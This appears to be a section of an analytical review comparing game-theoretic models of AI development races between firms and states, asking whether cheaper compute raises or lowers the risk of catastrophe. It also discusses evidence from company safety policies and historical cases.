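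Little is known about the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which making language models larger helped about as much with harmlessness as with helpfulness, but this is weak evidence about much more capable systems. The supervision games described earlier suggest that safety gets harder as performance improves, but not that θ is above α/β.

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove most of the claims. The number of developers in the model is fixed, so cheap compute can't bring in new developers. Because only relative performance matters in the model, nobody gains from having advanced AI sooner.

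### How many rounds are left

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the length of the race. Its rules are much like those of the many-round race described earlier. Two developers compete over W rounds for a final prize B and share an income b in each round. Working safely costs c per round, while working unsafely is v times as fast but carries a probability p of losing everything in a setback.

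Developers in this model form a population in which the less successful tend to copy the strategies of the more successful, and none of them works out its best strategy. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, b and c hardly matter because the prize is worth so much more than the income. Two safe developers get an average of B/(2W) each per round, while two unsafe ones get (1 − p)vB/(2W). Both are better off working safely if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, so safe work spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe work takes over even though developers would do better if they all worked safely.

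In a long race, the income matters more. One of the paper's examples has b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, a setback risk of 60% and a 10% chance each round that customers find out about unsafe work. The average payoffs per round are as follows, where x is the prize per round (B/W).

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5x + 1 | 0.84 |
| Always unsafe | 0.6x + 0.86 | 0.3x + 0.79 |

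Safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work if its two payoffs have a larger sum. This requires x to be below about 0.46, or the race to last more than about 22,000 rounds. Safe work would therefore spread in a race of 25,000 rounds, but unsafe work would take over in a race of 2,500.

A tenfold fall in the price of compute would not normally shorten a race that much. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, it would save about ten months. If advanced AI was five years away, the race would be 17% shorter. That would change the outcome only if the race would otherwise have lasted between about 22,000 and 26,000 rounds.

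Cheap compute could also make current products more profitable. If that raised b from 4 to 5, safe work could spread in races as short as about 5,500 rounds, which could easily outweigh the effect of a somewhat shorter race.

Han and colleagues also find that developers can be too careful. In a long race with a low risk of setbacks, safe work can spread even though every developer would earn more if they all took risks. They recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases. But they measure welfare by what the developers earn, and the public might have much more to lose from an accident than the developers do.

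### When safety advances encourage more risk

Cheaper compute could free up money for research that makes powerful systems safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how such research could make a disaster more likely.

In their model, two states compete to use a new military technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 there is no risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the enmity between the states. A disaster gives both −1.

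In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster, and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both states use it whenever they can. If its risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version. An advance that cut the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead tied states to switch from a technology with a 5% risk to one with a 16% risk.

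Once states are willing to use the most powerful version, further safety advances always reduce risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so a modest safety advance is more likely to reduce risk between them than between mild rivals.

Stafford and colleagues mention computer hardware among the things that determine what a state can build, so cheap chips might help a laggard catch up. If enmity is high and the laggard's older technology works fairly well, catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer has to gamble on technology it barely understands. If enmity is moderate, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard would otherwise have waited. These are best-case results, since Stafford and colleagues study the safest equilibrium when there are several.

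### Whether cheap compute brings in more teams

None of these models explains how many competitors enter. A simple way to study this is a contest in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. Suppose a team invests x, its rival invests y, and the team's chance of success is

ax/(b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance it could reach and b is the difficulty of the research. If each unit of investment costs c, as a share of the prize, the team breaks even only while total investment is at most a/c − b.

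Suppose b is 0.2, c is 1, and a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one. Their limits are then 0.3 and 0.2. If the stronger team cares only about succeeding and will accept breaking even, it invests 0.3, and the weaker team stays out because it would lose money. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the limits rise to 4.8 and 3.8. The stronger team invests more and still keeps its rival out, and its chance of success rises from 30% to 48%.

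Cheap compute can therefore make advanced AI more likely without adding competitors. If the stronger team wants to maximise profit, it invests less, which leaves room for the weaker team both before and after the price falls. A second prize, such as income from less advanced products, raises both teams' limits. The teams make no choice about safety in this contest, so it can't be used to predict how careful they would be.

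### Choosing how fast to go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and reaching the end of the period earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

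Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5,

where x is the share of compute spent on capability research, K is total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) is how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Quadrupling the compute for this research therefore doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability.

If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The 18 months and 75% are judgments from an AI Futures Project scenario. Racing is also an assumption of the model rather than a finding, because Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on capability research.

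Better hardware enters this model as a larger K. Suppose the companies had ten times as much compute from the start and divided it in the same way. The period would then last

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√10) = 7.9 months.

By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 90% if the dangers from using AI and from training stronger AI are equally important at every level of capability. The companies would have less than half as long to learn how to make AI safe. Ten times the compute doesn't speed up safety research in Gan's calibration, because the speed depends on safety's share of compute, not the total amount.

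If ten times the compute also made safety research √10 times as fast, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 49% instead. The effect of cheap compute in this model therefore depends mostly on how much it speeds up safety research. The truth probably lies between these two assumptions, because compute has helped with some safety problems much more than others.

These calculations keep the companies' choices fixed. Gan finds that when the period is shorter than about 13 months, companies with the same incentives race even faster. Adding companies also raises the total risk in the cases studied. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

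Companies in Gan's model choose a speed once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see what the other does and change speed at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI is above it. The firms race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. If the risk is in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

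Both firms would gain by pacing themselves if racing adds more to the yearly risk of disaster than it adds to yearly profit growth, roughly speaking. Suppose their profits grow 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both go no faster than safety research. Racing is then better for them only if it adds a disaster risk of less than about 5% a year. If cheaper chips doubled their top speed but didn't speed up safety research, profits would grow 20% a year if both raced, and the firms would accept an added risk of up to about 15% a year. Faster safety research would make pacing easier, but racing could still be an equilibrium even if safety research could almost keep up with the firms.

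### Fear of being second

Developers may also deploy dangerous AI because they expect a rival to do it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which competition pushes firms to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose from doing so.

For example, suppose the winner's prize is worth 10, each of two firms loses 20 in a disaster, and deployment has a 50% chance of causing one. A firm that deploys can expect to lose 5. A firm that waits while its rival deploys can expect to lose 10. If neither deploys, both get 0. Each firm should therefore wait if it trusts the other to wait, and otherwise deploy. The paper also finds that verifying research can slow development but make the end of the race less stable.

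*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and accounts for the gap in their capabilities. A state that is ahead may feel able to pause, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. The paper also describes a model by Abraham and colleagues in which a state's choice depends on when it expects advanced AI to arrive. In such a model, news of better chips could speed up a race before anyone used the chips.

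*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a situation in which states slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This works only if security is good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. If each chip did ten times the work with the same power, a project could use a tenth as many chips and would be easier to hide. Its owner could also replace damaged equipment more cheaply, so sabotage would cause a shorter delay.

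### Why the predictions differ

The table compares the models' predictions for a tenfold fall in the price of compute.

| Model | What cheaper compute changes | Effect on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Both developers buy more compute for safety and performance | Falls if θ is below α/β and rises if it is above |
| Han and colleagues | The race is shorter, and current products may earn more | Rises if the prize becomes more important than income, and falls if income grows enough |
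| Stafford and colleagues | The laggard catches up, or powerful systems become safer | Rises or falls, depending on enmity and how safe the systems become |
| Gan | The most dangerous period shortens from 18 months to about 8 | Rises from 75% to about 90%, or falls to about 49% if safety research speeds up as much as capability research |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can go faster | Probably rises if safety research stays at the same speed |

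Much of the disagreement is about how compute affects safety. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers can improve safety with the same chips they use for performance. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Han and colleagues treat safety as a cost that developers pay each round, so extra compute can't make their precautions work better.

The models also differ on whether time matters. In Gan's model, the main danger is that cheap compute leaves developers too little time for safety research. This can't happen in the model by Jensen and colleagues, because a developer there gains nothing from finishing sooner.

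The 90% figure is for an extra tenfold increase in compute that arrives all at once. The companies in Gan's model get ten times as much compute every 20 months anyway, so a gradual price fall over seven years might already be part of that growth.

### Do real developers trade safety for speed?

States have sometimes accepted shared dangers to gain an advantage over an enemy. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This would let them respond faster, but he knew it also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

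The other example is less convincing. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, so a race with Germany can't explain why the test went ahead.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han described earlier is a more direct test. Its unsafe players also moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, so by the short-race thresholds of 33% and 78%, unsafe play should have spread in the group with a 60% maximum risk and safe play in the group with a 90% maximum risk. The two groups did not differ significantly, which counts against the exact thresholds, but the idea that developers respond to each other's choices has better support.

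Some companies have written this kind of response into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. Both policies resemble the strategy of working safely until a rival stops doing so.

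A company worried about losing its lead would also have reason to drop a promise to stop training models it couldn't control, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But dropping the promise doesn't by itself show that Anthropic made its systems less safe, and the training pauses later that year show that competition doesn't always prevent companies from slowing down.

Companies have been more willing to agree to audits than to limits on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

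The same month, the heads of several leading companies supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to do it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The company heads may have meant that they would slow down if they could trust each other, but they could also have said the same thing at no risk while intending to keep racing.
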